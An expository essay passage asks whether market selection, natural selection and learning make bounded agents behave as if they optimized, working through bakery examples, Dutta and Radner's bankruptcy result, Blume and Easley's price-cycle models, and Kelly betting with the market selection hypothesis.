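# Do selection and learning make bounded agents approximately optimal?

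## The argument and the conditions it needs

Bounded agents, such as people, firms, animals and computer programs, have limited information, time and ability to calculate. Much of economics, evolutionary biology and game theory describes them as if they solved optimization problems correctly, although few people believe that they do. A common defence is that competition, natural selection and learning all retain what succeeds, so whatever remains after a while should behave roughly as an ideal agent would. This inference is the selection argument. It predicts as-if optimization, which is behaviour that matches the solution of an optimization problem, whether or not the agent solves one.

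Suppose a thousand bakeries each serve a different town. A loaf costs 4 to make, a bakery that charges a price p sells 20 − p loaves an hour, and rent and wages come to 60 an hour. The bakers don't know how demand depends on price. Some charge double the cost of a loaf, some triple it, some quadruple it, and some copy the price at a relative's shop. Hourly profit is (p − 4)(20 − p) − 60, or 4 − (p − 12)². It peaks at a price of 12 and is negative when the price is more than 2 above or below that. The bakers who double the cost charge 8, those who quadruple it charge 16, and both groups lose 12 an hour and close. Ten years later, every bakery still open charges between 10 and 14, close to the profit-maximizing price, though perhaps no baker can explain why those prices work.

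The surviving bakers charge close to the best price, and how close depends on rent and wages. If these came to 63, the surviving prices would run from 11 to 13; at 48, even the bakers who doubled or quadrupled would break even and survive. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that positive profit is enough for survival, while Milton Friedman's better-known version of 1953 took survival as grounds for assuming maximization. In some models, selection does lead to the exact optimum. Luo's model of monopolistic competition (many firms selling similar but not identical goods) does not assume that any firm aims at maximum profit, but the only long-run survivors produce at their profit-maximizing output. They also have the most efficient technology and the most favourable market conditions, so survival in that model depends on circumstances as well as behaviour.

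Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Agents in a population, or one agent at different times, behave in different ways, and the differences need not come from calculation.
2. Each way of behaving earns a score on some success measure, the quantity by which the process retains or discards behaviour. Profit, wealth growth, offspring and reward are examples.
3. The process retains or multiplies behaviour that scores well and discards behaviour that scores badly.
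4. An ideal agent's behaviour would score best, or nearly so.
5. The process has run long enough for high-scoring behaviour to crowd out the rest.
6. So the behaviour now present is close to an ideal agent's.

The six steps don't guarantee that the survivors will keep behaving well after conditions change. People who use the argument usually need that too, as when an economist predicts how the bakeries will respond to cheaper flour.

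### What "ideal" covers

The ideal agent of step 4 has consistent preferences and accurate beliefs, responds as well as possible to what others do, and lives among others who do the same. A process can produce one of these properties without the others.

Consistent preferences are the most basic. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a 2022 online essay on which kinds of agent a selective environment favours, describes a cleaning robot that wants the floor polished until it has polished it, and then wants the polish off. *Understanding Selection Theorems* has this robot applying and removing polish indefinitely. An agent whose choices avoid such loops, and meet some further requirements, is coherent: an observer can describe its choices as maximizing a single expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is

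EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, P(s) is the probability that the agent gives to each state, and u(a, s) is the value to the agent of taking action a in that state. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest total.

The formula does not ensure that an agent's probabilities are accurate. For example, a baker might earn 100 from a large batch on a dry day and lose 40 on a wet one, while a small batch earns 40 on a dry day and 20 on a wet one. If the baker thinks the chance of a dry day is 0.6, the expected earnings are 44 for the large batch and 32 for the small one, so the baker bakes the large batch. But if the true chance is 0.3, the baker earns an average of only 2 a day, compared with 26 from the small batch, despite being perfectly coherent.

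The opposite case makes it harder to infer correct beliefs from success. A baker who puts the chance at 0.4 is also wrong, but bakes small, just as a baker with the correct belief would. A process that acts only on takings treats the two alike. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the economic literature, Blume and Easley (2007) accordingly separate two questions about investors: whether markets favour rational rules for saving and investing, and whether, among expected-utility maximizers, markets favour those with correct beliefs. They add that economists can say little about asset prices from expected-utility maximization alone, without restricting beliefs.

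Regret gives a way to grade an agent without asking what it believes. It is the shortfall of what the agent earned against a stated benchmark. Here are five days of the same baker's trade:

| | Dry | Wet | Wet | Wet | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch every day | 100 | −40 | −40 | −40 | 100 | 80 |
| Small batch every day | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| The baker's actual choices | large, 100 | large, −40 | small, 20 | large, −40 | small, 40 | 80 |

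The baker's regret is 60, or 12 a day, against the best fixed action, which is a small batch every day. It is 180 against a policy of following a perfect weather forecast, which would have earned 260. A baker who had made a small batch every day would have had no regret against the best fixed action, but still 120 against the forecast policy. "Low regret" therefore means little unless the benchmark is stated, since a mediocre agent can look ideal against a weak one.

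When other agents are part of the environment, doing well means responding to them. Put two bakeries in one town and let each choose a high or a low price. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's:

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A charges low | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

A earns more by charging low whatever B does: 14 rather than 10 if B charges high, and 6 rather than 2 if B charges low. The high price is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better whatever the other player does. The same holds for B. Both charging low is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, since either bakery would drop from 6 to 2 by raising its price. Yet both would earn more, 10 each, if both charged high. Even a process that reliably leads to equilibrium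 may therefore produce an outcome the participants don't like.

Most games have no dominated strategy to simplify them this way, and in those games players can respond well without reaching equilibrium. Suppose there are two food carts and two street corners, and each owner wants a corner without the other cart. Both start on the same corner. Each day, each owner makes a best response to where the other was the day before, so both move to the empty corner, then both move back the next day, and they never settle.

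Learning can also produce one feature of ideal behaviour in agents who lack most of the others. In *Simple Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2012) describe players who form no beliefs about one another and do not try to make a best response. Each switches away from the current action with a probability proportional to the regret for not having switched in the past. If everyone in a repeated game plays this way, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play in which no player gains by departing from their recommended action. Nash equilibrium is much harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell report that no rule in which players ignore one another's payoffs can reasonably be expected to lead to it in every game.

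### Three processes that go by one name

Friedman illustrated as-if optimization with an expert pool player, firms, and the leaves of a tree, which are arranged as if the tree had maximized its exposure to sunlight. The biologist David Sloan Wilson (2012) points out in *A tale of two classics* that these examples result from different processes: hours of play trained the player, the elimination of other firms left the surviving ones, and genetic evolution arranged the leaves.

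Selection among agents works through survival or wealth. In the thousand towns, the average price can move toward 12 without any baker changing a price, because the mix of bakers changes. In a financial market, a trader whose wealth grows more slowly than other people's gradually has less effect on prices, even without leaving the market. Selection among inherited types works through reproduction. Individuals die in any case, but a type persists if it leaves more offspring than its rivals. Learning happens inside one agent, which repeats actions that have worked well and drops those that have not. A learner can sometimes also work out what an untried action would have earned, as in the regret table, whereas market selection acts only on prices that bakers actually charged. Training AI systems is mostly learning in this sense, though developers also keep some designs and scrap others.

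A finding about one process, such as selection, does not automatically apply to another, such as learning. A rich owner can keep a bakery open at a loss for decades and learn nothing, while a baker who learns quickly may find the right price before competition has forced any bakery to close.

### Six conditions

The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's version with simple models of an industry in his 1964 dissertation. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. Six such assumptions matter across firms, traders, organisms and learners. Most people who disagree about the selection argument accept its general form but dispute which of these assumptions hold, and where.

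1. The near-optimal behaviour is present among the candidates. If no firm maximizes profit, Blume and Easley note, no profit-maximizing firm can be selected. Had every baker doubled or quadrupled the cost of a loaf, all thousand would have closed. A learner who moves only by small improvements faces a similar limit, which Alchian compared to a near-sighted grasshopper that can climb to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the mound.

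2. The process retains that behaviour and copies it. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter on selection well beyond biology, asks for replication that is accurate but not too accurate, since perfect copies supply nothing new to select from. *Universal Selection Theory* treats this as one of the basic requirements for selection to produce any fit at all. Copying can also spread the wrong thing. A rival who admires a successful bakery may copy its oven and miss its pricing rule. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 introduction to research on how firms evolve, describes harmful traits that "hitchhike" alongside useful ones and become common with them.

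3. The success measure agrees with the ideal. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, give a case where it does not. They define profit as the expected discounted sum of payments to a firm's owners. A manager who maximizes that sum pays out everything above a certain level of capital, because beyond that level another dollar is worth more to the owners than to the firm. The firm's capital therefore never grows past the limit, and sooner or later a run of losses bankrupts it. A firm that pays out steadily at less than its average earnings has some chance of lasting for ever. Survival being relative, it can reward harm too: Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may outlast profit maximizers by hurting itself a little and them more.

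4. The ranking of behaviours stays fixed as the population changes. With a town to each bakery, one baker's success never altered what was best for another. In a shared market it does, since every firm that grows adds to supply and moves prices. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, built a model in which firms can grow only out of their own earnings. Under fairly mild assumptions the firms that fail to maximize profit do disappear. Yet prices and outputs can go on cycling, or wander without any regular pattern, and the economy need never reach the equilibrium that a textbook would predict for profit-maximizing firms. So the claim that maximizers survive and the claim that the market ends up where maximizers would take it are separate, and the first can hold while the second fails.

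5. There is enough time. Suppose that firms with a better rule grow one per cent a year faster than everyone else and start with a thousandth of the market. They need about 694 years to reach half of it; with a ten per cent advantage they need about 72. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites models in which competition among organizations takes a very long time to approach a steady state, and in which weak strategies with an early foothold often hold on. Waiting does not always help, either. Where luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best performers after a long run may owe more to luck than to skill.

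6. The cases of interest resemble those on which the process acted. Let the cost of a loaf fall from 4 to 2, which moves the best price from 12 to 11. A baker who has always charged 12 out of habit now earns 20 an hour. A baker who has always tripled the cost charges 6 and loses 4. Under the old costs the two were indistinguishable, and no amount of competition could have separated them. *The Things We Do*, a book on behaviour and its causes, uses the psychologist Henry Plotkin's phrase for the same difficulty in biology, the "uncertain futures problem": natural selection cannot prepare organisms for environments that have not arrived yet. Learning within a lifetime is a partial remedy, but it has its own version of the problem. Researchers on organizations speak of a "competency trap" when a firm has become good at something that its new circumstances no longer reward.

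## The view that competition makes firms act as if they maximized profit

In the 1940s economists disagreed about whether business people set prices as textbooks describe, by comparing the cost of one more unit with the revenue it would bring. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces the dispute to a 1939 article by Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, who argued that firms instead use a rule of thumb based on full cost. Richard Lester concluded from such evidence that the theory was wrong. Fritz Machlup replied that business people do think in the textbook way, so the theory was right. Alchian thought both positions irrelevant, because a theory of markets depends on which firms survive, whatever their owners were thinking.

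Alchian started from uncertainty. Any plan has a range of possible results, and the ranges of different plans overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit and another a narrower spread, it makes no sense to ask which has the maximum profit, so Alchian concluded that "maximize profits" cannot guide a choice. Selection can still operate, because it depends only on which firms actually made money and which lost it.

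Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned a route. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will be there instead, without any traveller having changed course.

A firm's long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrows a game from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if the players left the game to their heirs. A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started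 out.

Alchian then adds some purposeful behavior. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which would explain conventional markups and accounting ratios that nobody can justify. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. In this account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. When the economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological comparison, Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on it. Levallois argues that the theory's logic draws more on statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, than on biology.

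Stephen Enke, who had urged his colleague Alchian to publish, made a stronger claim in 1951. He argued that where firms compete actively, only those that "almost or completely" optimize will earn enough to survive in the long run (quoted in Blume and Easley's survey). An economist can then predict the industry's behaviour as if every firm knew how to maximize. In the bakery example, if competition for premises raises rent and wages from 60 an hour to 64, a baker charging exactly 12 breaks even and everyone else loses money. Enke excluded isolated monopolies, which don't face this pressure.

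Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that a firm will prosper and expand if its behaviour matches informed profit maximization, and will otherwise lose resources, whether that behaviour comes from habit, pure chance or something else. He concluded that economists may assume firms maximize profit, largely because the assumption summarizes the conditions for survival. But he gave this selection argument less weight than the many occasions on which economists had applied the assumption and not found its predictions contradicted, though he admitted that this record was hard to document.

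### How far apart Alchian and Friedman are

Alchian's claim is about which existing firms will survive. As he puts it, the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Friedman's claim can be used to predict how firms will respond to a change. In a simple case, one claim can be true while the other is false.

Suppose the surviving bakeries charge prices spread evenly between 10 and 14 and never change them. If the cost of a loaf rises from 4 to 4.20, the most profitable price becomes 12.10, and only prices between about 10.55 and 13.65 still cover the rent. The bakeries outside that range close, and the average price rises from 12 to 12.10, as it would if every baker maximized profit. If the cost instead falls to 3.80, the most profitable price drops to 11.90, but every price from 10 to 14 remains profitable, so no bakery closes and the average stays at 12 until new bakeries try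 different prices.

Alchian was confident about predictions of the first kind. If wages rise, he argued, firms that use less labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will use less labour even if every owner says in a survey that wages don't affect hiring. But he warned that economists might be claiming too much if they argued that behaviour converges on what a firm with perfect foresight would have done.

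### Growth out of earnings

Neither Alchian nor Friedman modelled how the better firms displace the rest. Winter, and later Nelson and Winter in a 1982 book, supplied a mechanism: a firm pays for its expansion out of the earnings it keeps. If a firm reinvests everything and earns a return g each year, its capital after t years is

K(t) = K(0) · (1 + g)ᵗ.

Suppose two firms start at equal size, and one follows a rule that returns 8 per cent a year while the other's rule returns 5 per cent. After 100 years the first holds about 94 per cent of their joint capital. Nelson and Winter keep prices fixed and give all firms the same technology. Under these assumptions, the 8 per cent rule remains better however large the firms using it become, and it eventually takes over.

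The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to this style of defence in 1957. If selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, he wrote, then economists "should postulate that basis itself" and work out what follows from it. A defender of Friedman can reply that a simple theory is worth using wherever it is accurate enough, as engineers ignore air resistance when a compact ball falls a short way. That reply is fair where someone has checked the accuracy, but then the check supports the assumption and the appeal to selection adds little.

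Winter objected that Friedman treated what determines a firm's behaviour as unimportant. Suppose each baker tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to charge 8 or 12. A baker who has charged mostly 12 for a month is richer than the others, but is just as likely to charge 8 tomorrow. Selection here makes lucky bakers richer without changing how anyone behaves. To change behaviour, it needs firms to keep their successful rules as they grow, or others to copy them. Nelson and Winter dealt with this by giving their firms decision rules at birth. Imitation, as in Alchian's account, is another solution. Hodgson (1994) remarks in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique remains much less well known than the essay it attacked.

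Nelson and Winter saw another problem with their own mechanism: as successful firms grow and market conditions change, a different rule may become the most profitable. Blume and Easley partly answer this with their 2002 model, in which prices change. A profit maximizer still drives out a rival if its return is never lower than the rival's and repeatedly exceeds it by some fixed proportion, provided their owners are equally patient. If they aren't, a less profitable firm can grow faster because its owner reinvests more. A firm whose owner reinvests 96 per cent of revenue and earns 6 per cent on capital grows by 1.8 per cent a year, while one whose owner reinvests 98 per cent and earns only 5 per cent grows by 2.9 per cent.

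### Why value-maximizing firms go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner's firms fail for a reason unrelated to rivals or prices. For example, a firm might earn an average of 1 million a year, with a standard deviation of 2 million. It adds its earnings to a cash reserve, pays dividends from it, and goes bankrupt when the reserve reaches zero. The owners discount future dividends at 10 per cent a year, and the manager wants to maximize the expected discounted total.

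Extra cash in the reserve does not raise earnings in this example. It only makes bankruptcy less likely, and this protection is worth less the more cash the firm already has. Another million in the firm is worth 4.20 million to the owners when the reserve is almost empty, 1.77 million when it holds 2 million, and 1.10 million when it holds 4 million. At 5.74 million the figure falls to exactly 1 million, so the manager pays out nothing below that limit and everything above it. In general, Dutta and Radner find that the limit is

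b = 2 · ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ),

where θ and −λ are the two solutions for x of ½sx² + mx − r = 0, and m is average yearly earnings, s their variance and r the discount rate. With m = 1, s = 4 and r = 0.1, θ is about 0.085 and λ about 0.585.

Compare this firm with one that pays a steady 0.8 million a year come what may. Both begin with 5.74 million and have the same six years of trading (all sums in millions):

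| Year | Earnings | Maximizer's dividend | Maximizer's reserve | Steady payer's dividend | Steady payer's reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5.74 | 0.8 | 7.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.74 | 0.8 | 11.14 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.74 | 0.8 | 13.34 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 3.74 | 0.8 | 10.54 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 2.74 | 0.8 | 8.74 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | bankrupt | 0.8 | 4.94 |

The maximizer's owners profited in the good years, but that money was no longer available in the bad ones. A run of losses like this is bound to come eventually, because each time the reserve is at its limit, there is some chance p that it will fall to zero before returning to that limit. The chance of surviving n such rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Starting from a full reserve, the maximizer lasts 27.5 years on average.

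The steady payer's reserve has no ceiling and tends to grow by 0.2 million a year. The firm's chance of never going bankrupt is 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s), or about 44 per cent, where w is the yearly dividend and y is the starting reserve. If a thousand firms of each kind start together, about 22 maximizers and 470 steady payers will still be trading after a century. Yet the maximizer was the better investment at the start, because its expected discounted dividends were 10 million, against 6.4 million for the steady payer.

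Investors would refuse to fund the steady payer if there were enough projects as good as the maximizer's to absorb all the available capital. Per million invested, the steady payer offers dividends worth 1.11 million, while the maximizer could offer up to 1.74 million, so every funded firm would then maximize. Dutta and Radner think this case is unusual because firms differ in how productive they are. Once the best projects are funded, investors have to accept a lower return on the rest, and a productive firm can match that return without maximizing. Copying the best technology would prevent this only if rivals could do it instantly and without limit.

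New firms do not restore the maximizers' share either. Suppose one firm of each kind opens every year with a reserve of 5.74 million. In the long run, about 27 or 28 maximizers will be operating at any time, as new ones replace those that fail. But the steady payers that never fail accumulate at a rate of 44 a century, so the maximizers' share of all firms tends to zero.

If each new round of finance costs more than the last, rescue by the owners only delays the firm's failure, since they will eventually prefer to close it. Takeovers are a more serious concern for the result. A firm whose reserve keeps growing is an attractive target, and Dutta and Radner concede that the threat of a takeover might restrain a hoarding manager, though perhaps not completely.

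The result also depends on what "profit" means. Nelson and Winter use the word for earnings, not dividends, and Dutta and Radner accept that selection would favour maximizers in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model. Dutta and Radner chose dividends because a firm that maximized its discounted earnings would never pay its owners anything, which seems a good reason. Counting firms is less clearly the right way to measure success, because anyone trying to predict an industry's prices would care more about how much wealth each type of firm holds. In a related model by Dutta and Sundaram, which Dutta and Radner cite, firms intent on survival become the great majority, but the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth.

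### When prices keep moving

In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, all firms buy the same input, sell their output a period later and reinvest a fixed share of the revenue. Each firm uses its capital as profitably as its technology allows, and there are no random losses. The first example has two goods, say bread and butter. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and firm 2 makes 0.001 of bread and 1 of butter.

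Consumers want the goods together, so a glut of one makes it very cheap. If x is the output of bread and y the output of butter, the price of bread relative to butter is (x/y)^(ρ−1), where a lower ρ means that consumers are less willing to replace one good with the other. At ρ = −3, 10 per cent more bread for the same butter cuts the relative price of bread by about 32 per cent. Firm 1's share of the industry's capital, R, then changes from one period to the next by the rule

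R(next) = R · (x^(ρ−1) + 0.1·y^(ρ−1)) / (x^ρ + y^ρ).

When firm 1's share is 0.533, neither firm gains or loses share, and the economy produces the textbook equilibrium output. If firm 1 starts at 0.60 instead, there is too much bread. The price of bread drops, firm 1 loses money, and its share falls to 0.40. Bread is then scarce and expensive, so firm 1 makes a large profit and its share jumps to 0.81. The next three values are 0.33, 0.91 and 0.51. The industry keeps overshooting even though neither firm makes a mistake with the capital it has.

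Whether this happens depends on how sharply prices react. When ρ is above about −1.49, the swings die out and the textbook prediction is right in the long run. Just below that value, the shares alternate forever between two levels. As ρ falls further, they cycle among four levels, and at low enough values they follow no regular pattern.

In the second example, the swings also change who survives. There are four firms, and the last two are inefficient. Spreading input 90 to 10 between the techniques of firms 1 and 2 yields more of both goods than firm 3 does, and a 30 to 70 split beats firm 4 in the same way. In the textbook equilibrium only firms 1 and 2 would operate. But at ρ = −8 the economy settles into a cycle of two periods in which only firms 3 and 4 remain. At the prices in that cycle, each firm's capital would be multiplied as follows:

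| | Bread and butter per unit of input | Butter dear | Bread dear | Over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 and 1 | 1.81 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 and 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Firm 1 has the highest average return of the four, 1.25 a period, but it still shrinks. Capital compounds, so a firm whose capital halves and then doubles ends up where it began, whatever its average return. The swings hurt the specialists most. The inefficient firms lose less in their bad periods because they make a more even mix of goods. For low enough ρ, an entrepreneur who discovers firm 1's technique and enters against firms 3 and 4 will lose everything. Blume and Easley's simulations give the same result even when the newcomer starts with a third of the industry's capital.

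This does not contradict their finding that maximizers drive out less profitable rivals, because neither efficient firm earns more than the inefficient ones in every period. If firms 1 and 2 merged, the new firm could move capital between the two techniques as prices changed, and it would eventually drive the others out.

Outside investors could in principle do the same job as the merger. A firm in a two-period cycle makes predictable losses, so a well-informed investor would fund it only in the good periods. When Blume and Easley add investors and lenders who all forecast correctly, inefficient firms never get any money. The textbook outcome then holds from the first day, so selection plays no part in producing it. If some investors forecast badly, an inefficient firm can last as long as they have money to put into it, so its survival depends on whether markets take wealth away from people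 with false beliefs.

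## The view that markets pass wealth to traders with accurate beliefs

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets take wealth away from people with false beliefs. Paul Cootner gave an early version in 1964, arguing that traders who forecast better than average grow richer, so their forecasts count for more in the price and the price moves closer to the true value. Blume and Easley (2008) remark in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that people believed this for a long time "without any apparent justification". A justification eventually came from mathematics that was first developed to study gambling.

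### Why a gambler should bet the true probabilities

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of ball games over an unreliable wire while the bookmaker is still taking bets. Suppose the reports are right 60 per cent of the time and the bookmaker pays even money. Staking everything on the reported winner each time gives the highest expected wealth, multiplying it by 1.2 with each bet. After 20 bets the expected fortune is 38 times the original, but the chance that the gambler has any money left is only about one in 27,000.

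The gambler can avoid ruin by staking a fixed share f of the current fortune. Each win multiplies the fortune by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so over many bets its logarithm grows at an average rate of

G = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

| Share staked | Expected wealth after one bet | Long-run growth rate G |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.0150 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 0.0201 |
| 40% | 1.08 | −0.0024 |
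| 50% | 1.10 | −0.0340 |
| 100% | 1.20 | certain ruin |

A gambler who bets half their fortune each time expects to gain 10 per cent on every bet, but the fortune shrinks towards zero. Firm 1 in the bread-and-butter industry shrank for the same reason.

The best share is 20 per cent. The gambler can place the same bet by putting 60 per cent of the fortune on the named team and 40 per cent on the other, because at even money the two 40s cancel. Kelly showed that in this form the rule works for any number of outcomes and any odds, provided that the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler puts on each outcome a share of the fortune equal to its true probability and ignores the odds altogether. If the true probabilities are p(s) and the odds correspond to probabilities q(s), the fortune grows at the rate

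G = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s)).

This sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far the probabilities q are from the true ones. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. For a true chance of 0.6 and even odds, it is 0.0201, as in the table, so the gambler's growth rate measures the bookmaker's error.

Kelly proved that this gambler eventually gets ahead of any rival who divides the money in different fixed proportions, and then stays ahead. Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the comparison to rivals who may change their bets however they like. If a rival's bets never come to resemble the Kelly bettor's, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's fortune to the rival's grows without limit. No other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a very large target fortune. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends these results to a wider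 class of gambles and shows that, at every date, the expected ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1.

The hypothesis that markets pass wealth to traders with accurate beliefs depends on traders reinvesting their winnings. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and he will eventually have more money than anyone who divides it. A rational person may also not want the fastest growth, which is a problem for the hypothesis when such people trade with each other.

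### A market made of Kelly bettors

Suppose that either event A or event B happens each period, and that the true chance of A is always 0.6. Traders can buy and sell a claim that pays if A happens and another that pays if B happens. The market is therefore complete, meaning that it has a claim on every possible future event.

If all the traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling consumption adds the same satisfaction for rich and poor, they all save the same share of their wealth. Each trader divides these savings between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities they assign, as a Kelly bettor would, but the traders disagree about those probabilities. Afterward, those who bet on the outcome that occurred divide the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on it.

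Let r(i) be trader i's share of total wealth and b(i) the trader's probability for A. The price of the claim on A is

q = Σ r(i) · b(i),

the average belief weighted by wealth. If A happens, trader i's share becomes r(i) · b(i)/q. If B happens, it becomes r(i) · (1 − b(i))/(1 − q).

These are also the formulas of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities after new evidence. A forecaster who doesn't know which trader is right, and gives trader i's view the probability r(i), assigns A the probability q. After seeing A, the forecaster revises r(i) to r(i) · b(i)/q. The market price therefore moves exactly as a Bayesian's forecast would, although no trader in this market ever changes their beliefs. The same rule appears in evolutionary game theory as the replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. Norman derives the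 rule for consumption shares under logarithmic utility.

Now let there be two traders with equal wealth, one who correctly believes that the chance of A is 0.6 and one who believes it is 0.5. The price of A starts at 0.55. Each time A happens, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each time B happens it changes by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore drifts upward by

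0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 = 0.0201

a period, which is again the relative entropy of the mistaken belief. At that rate it takes about 229 periods to reach a ratio of 100 to 1, when the price is 0.599. That is less than a year if the traders bet every working day and more than two centuries if they bet once a year. Luck also matters for a long time. After 229 periods there is still about a 7 per cent chance that the mistaken trader is the richer of the two.

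If no trader's belief is correct, the price settles on the one that is least wrong. Suppose one trader believes 0.5 and the other 0.75, while the truth is still 0.6. With equal wealth, the price starts at 0.625, which is closer to the truth than either belief. The relative entropies are 0.0201 and 0.0541, so the second trader's share of wealth tends to zero and the price moves to 0.5. Competition therefore makes the price less accurate in this case. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, conclude that selection alone cannot make a market better informed in the long run than its fittest trader. A market could do better if traders' opposite errors continued to cancel out. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* gives conditions for this in a model where some traders partly adjust their beliefs to a market consensus.

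### Rational rules that lose

In the two-trader market, both traders used Kelly's rule. In a 1992 paper, *Evolution and Market Behavior*, Blume and Easley studied what happens when traders invest by arbitrary rules. They found that wealth moves to the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share. Suppose one trader saves at least as large a share of their wealth as anyone else and splits those savings across assets in proportion to the true probabilities. If nobody else's rule does as well, that trader eventually owns everything.

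This view supports rationality less than it seems to, because a trader with accurate beliefs can still lose everything by maximising expected wealth. Suppose that all traders save the same share of their wealth. One of them owns a tenth of all wealth, knows that claim A pays 1 with probability 0.6, and wants the highest expected wealth next period. The others put half on each claim without thinking about probabilities. Even if the accurate trader puts everything on A, its price is only 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55, which is below its expected payoff of 0.6. The accurate trader therefore puts everything on A, and has a 40 per cent chance of losing it all in the first period to traders who never formed a belief.

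Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, similarly describes the 1992 result as showing that if nobody uses the logarithmic rule, the traders who predict best may not prosper most. Accurate beliefs were enough in the two-trader market only because logarithmic utility led the trader who held them to make the bets that maximized wealth growth.

### Letting traders choose how much to save

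The 1992 model compared traders with the same savings rule. Sandroni let traders choose their own saving and found that, among equally patient traders, those who make accurate predictions do prosper most. Traders who predict badly lose their wealth, and prices converge to what they would be if everyone held correct beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general version covering every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Complete markets produce such allocations. The result needs these assumptions:

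- The market is complete, so traders who disagree about anything can bet on it.
- The total endowment, meaning all the income that traders have to share, always stays between two fixed positive limits.
- A finite number of traders live forever and maximize expected utility. Their utility is time-separable: it is a sum of the utilities from consumption at each date, with a constant discount factor that reduces the weight of later dates.
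- Extra consumption is worth less the more a trader already has, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- No trader gives zero probability to something that can happen.

Risk attitudes do not affect who survives under these assumptions, and the reason is a short calculation. In a complete market all traders pay the same price for consumption after any given history of events. Each buys until the value of a little more consumption, multiplied by the trader's probability for that history and discounted for the delay, is proportional to the price. Dividing trader 2's condition by trader 1's removes the price:

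u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) = k · (β₁/β₂)ᵗ · P₁(history)/P₂(history).

Here u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption to someone who already consumes c, β is the discount factor, t is the number of periods, and k is a constant that depends on initial wealth. The right-hand side does not contain the utility functions. Suppose it grows without limit because trader 1's beliefs fit events better. Total consumption is bounded, so u₁′(c₁) cannot fall to zero. Hence u₂′(c₂) must grow without limit, which happens only if trader 2's consumption falls to zero. A trader whose share of consumption or wealth tends to zero, as trader 2's does here, is said to vanish, and any other trader is said to survive.

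Risk attitudes do change how long this takes. In the example with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5, a mistaken trader with logarithmic utility whose consumption is already small loses about 2 per cent of it each period. A mistaken trader who is four times as risk-averse loses about half a per cent, so a hundredfold fall in consumption takes around 915 periods instead of 229.

The theorem does not cover the accurate trader who staked everything on A, because that trader did not mind the risk of ending up with nothing. Smaller departures from Kelly's rule do no lasting damage here, because traders choose their saving and investments together. They give up consumption in histories they think unlikely in exchange for more in histories they think likely, so a trader with accurate beliefs has more in the histories that tend to occur.

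### How patience can make up for error

When the chance of each event is the same in every period and every trader believes so, the long-run average of the calculation reduces to a single number for each trader, the survival index:

s = ln β − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs.

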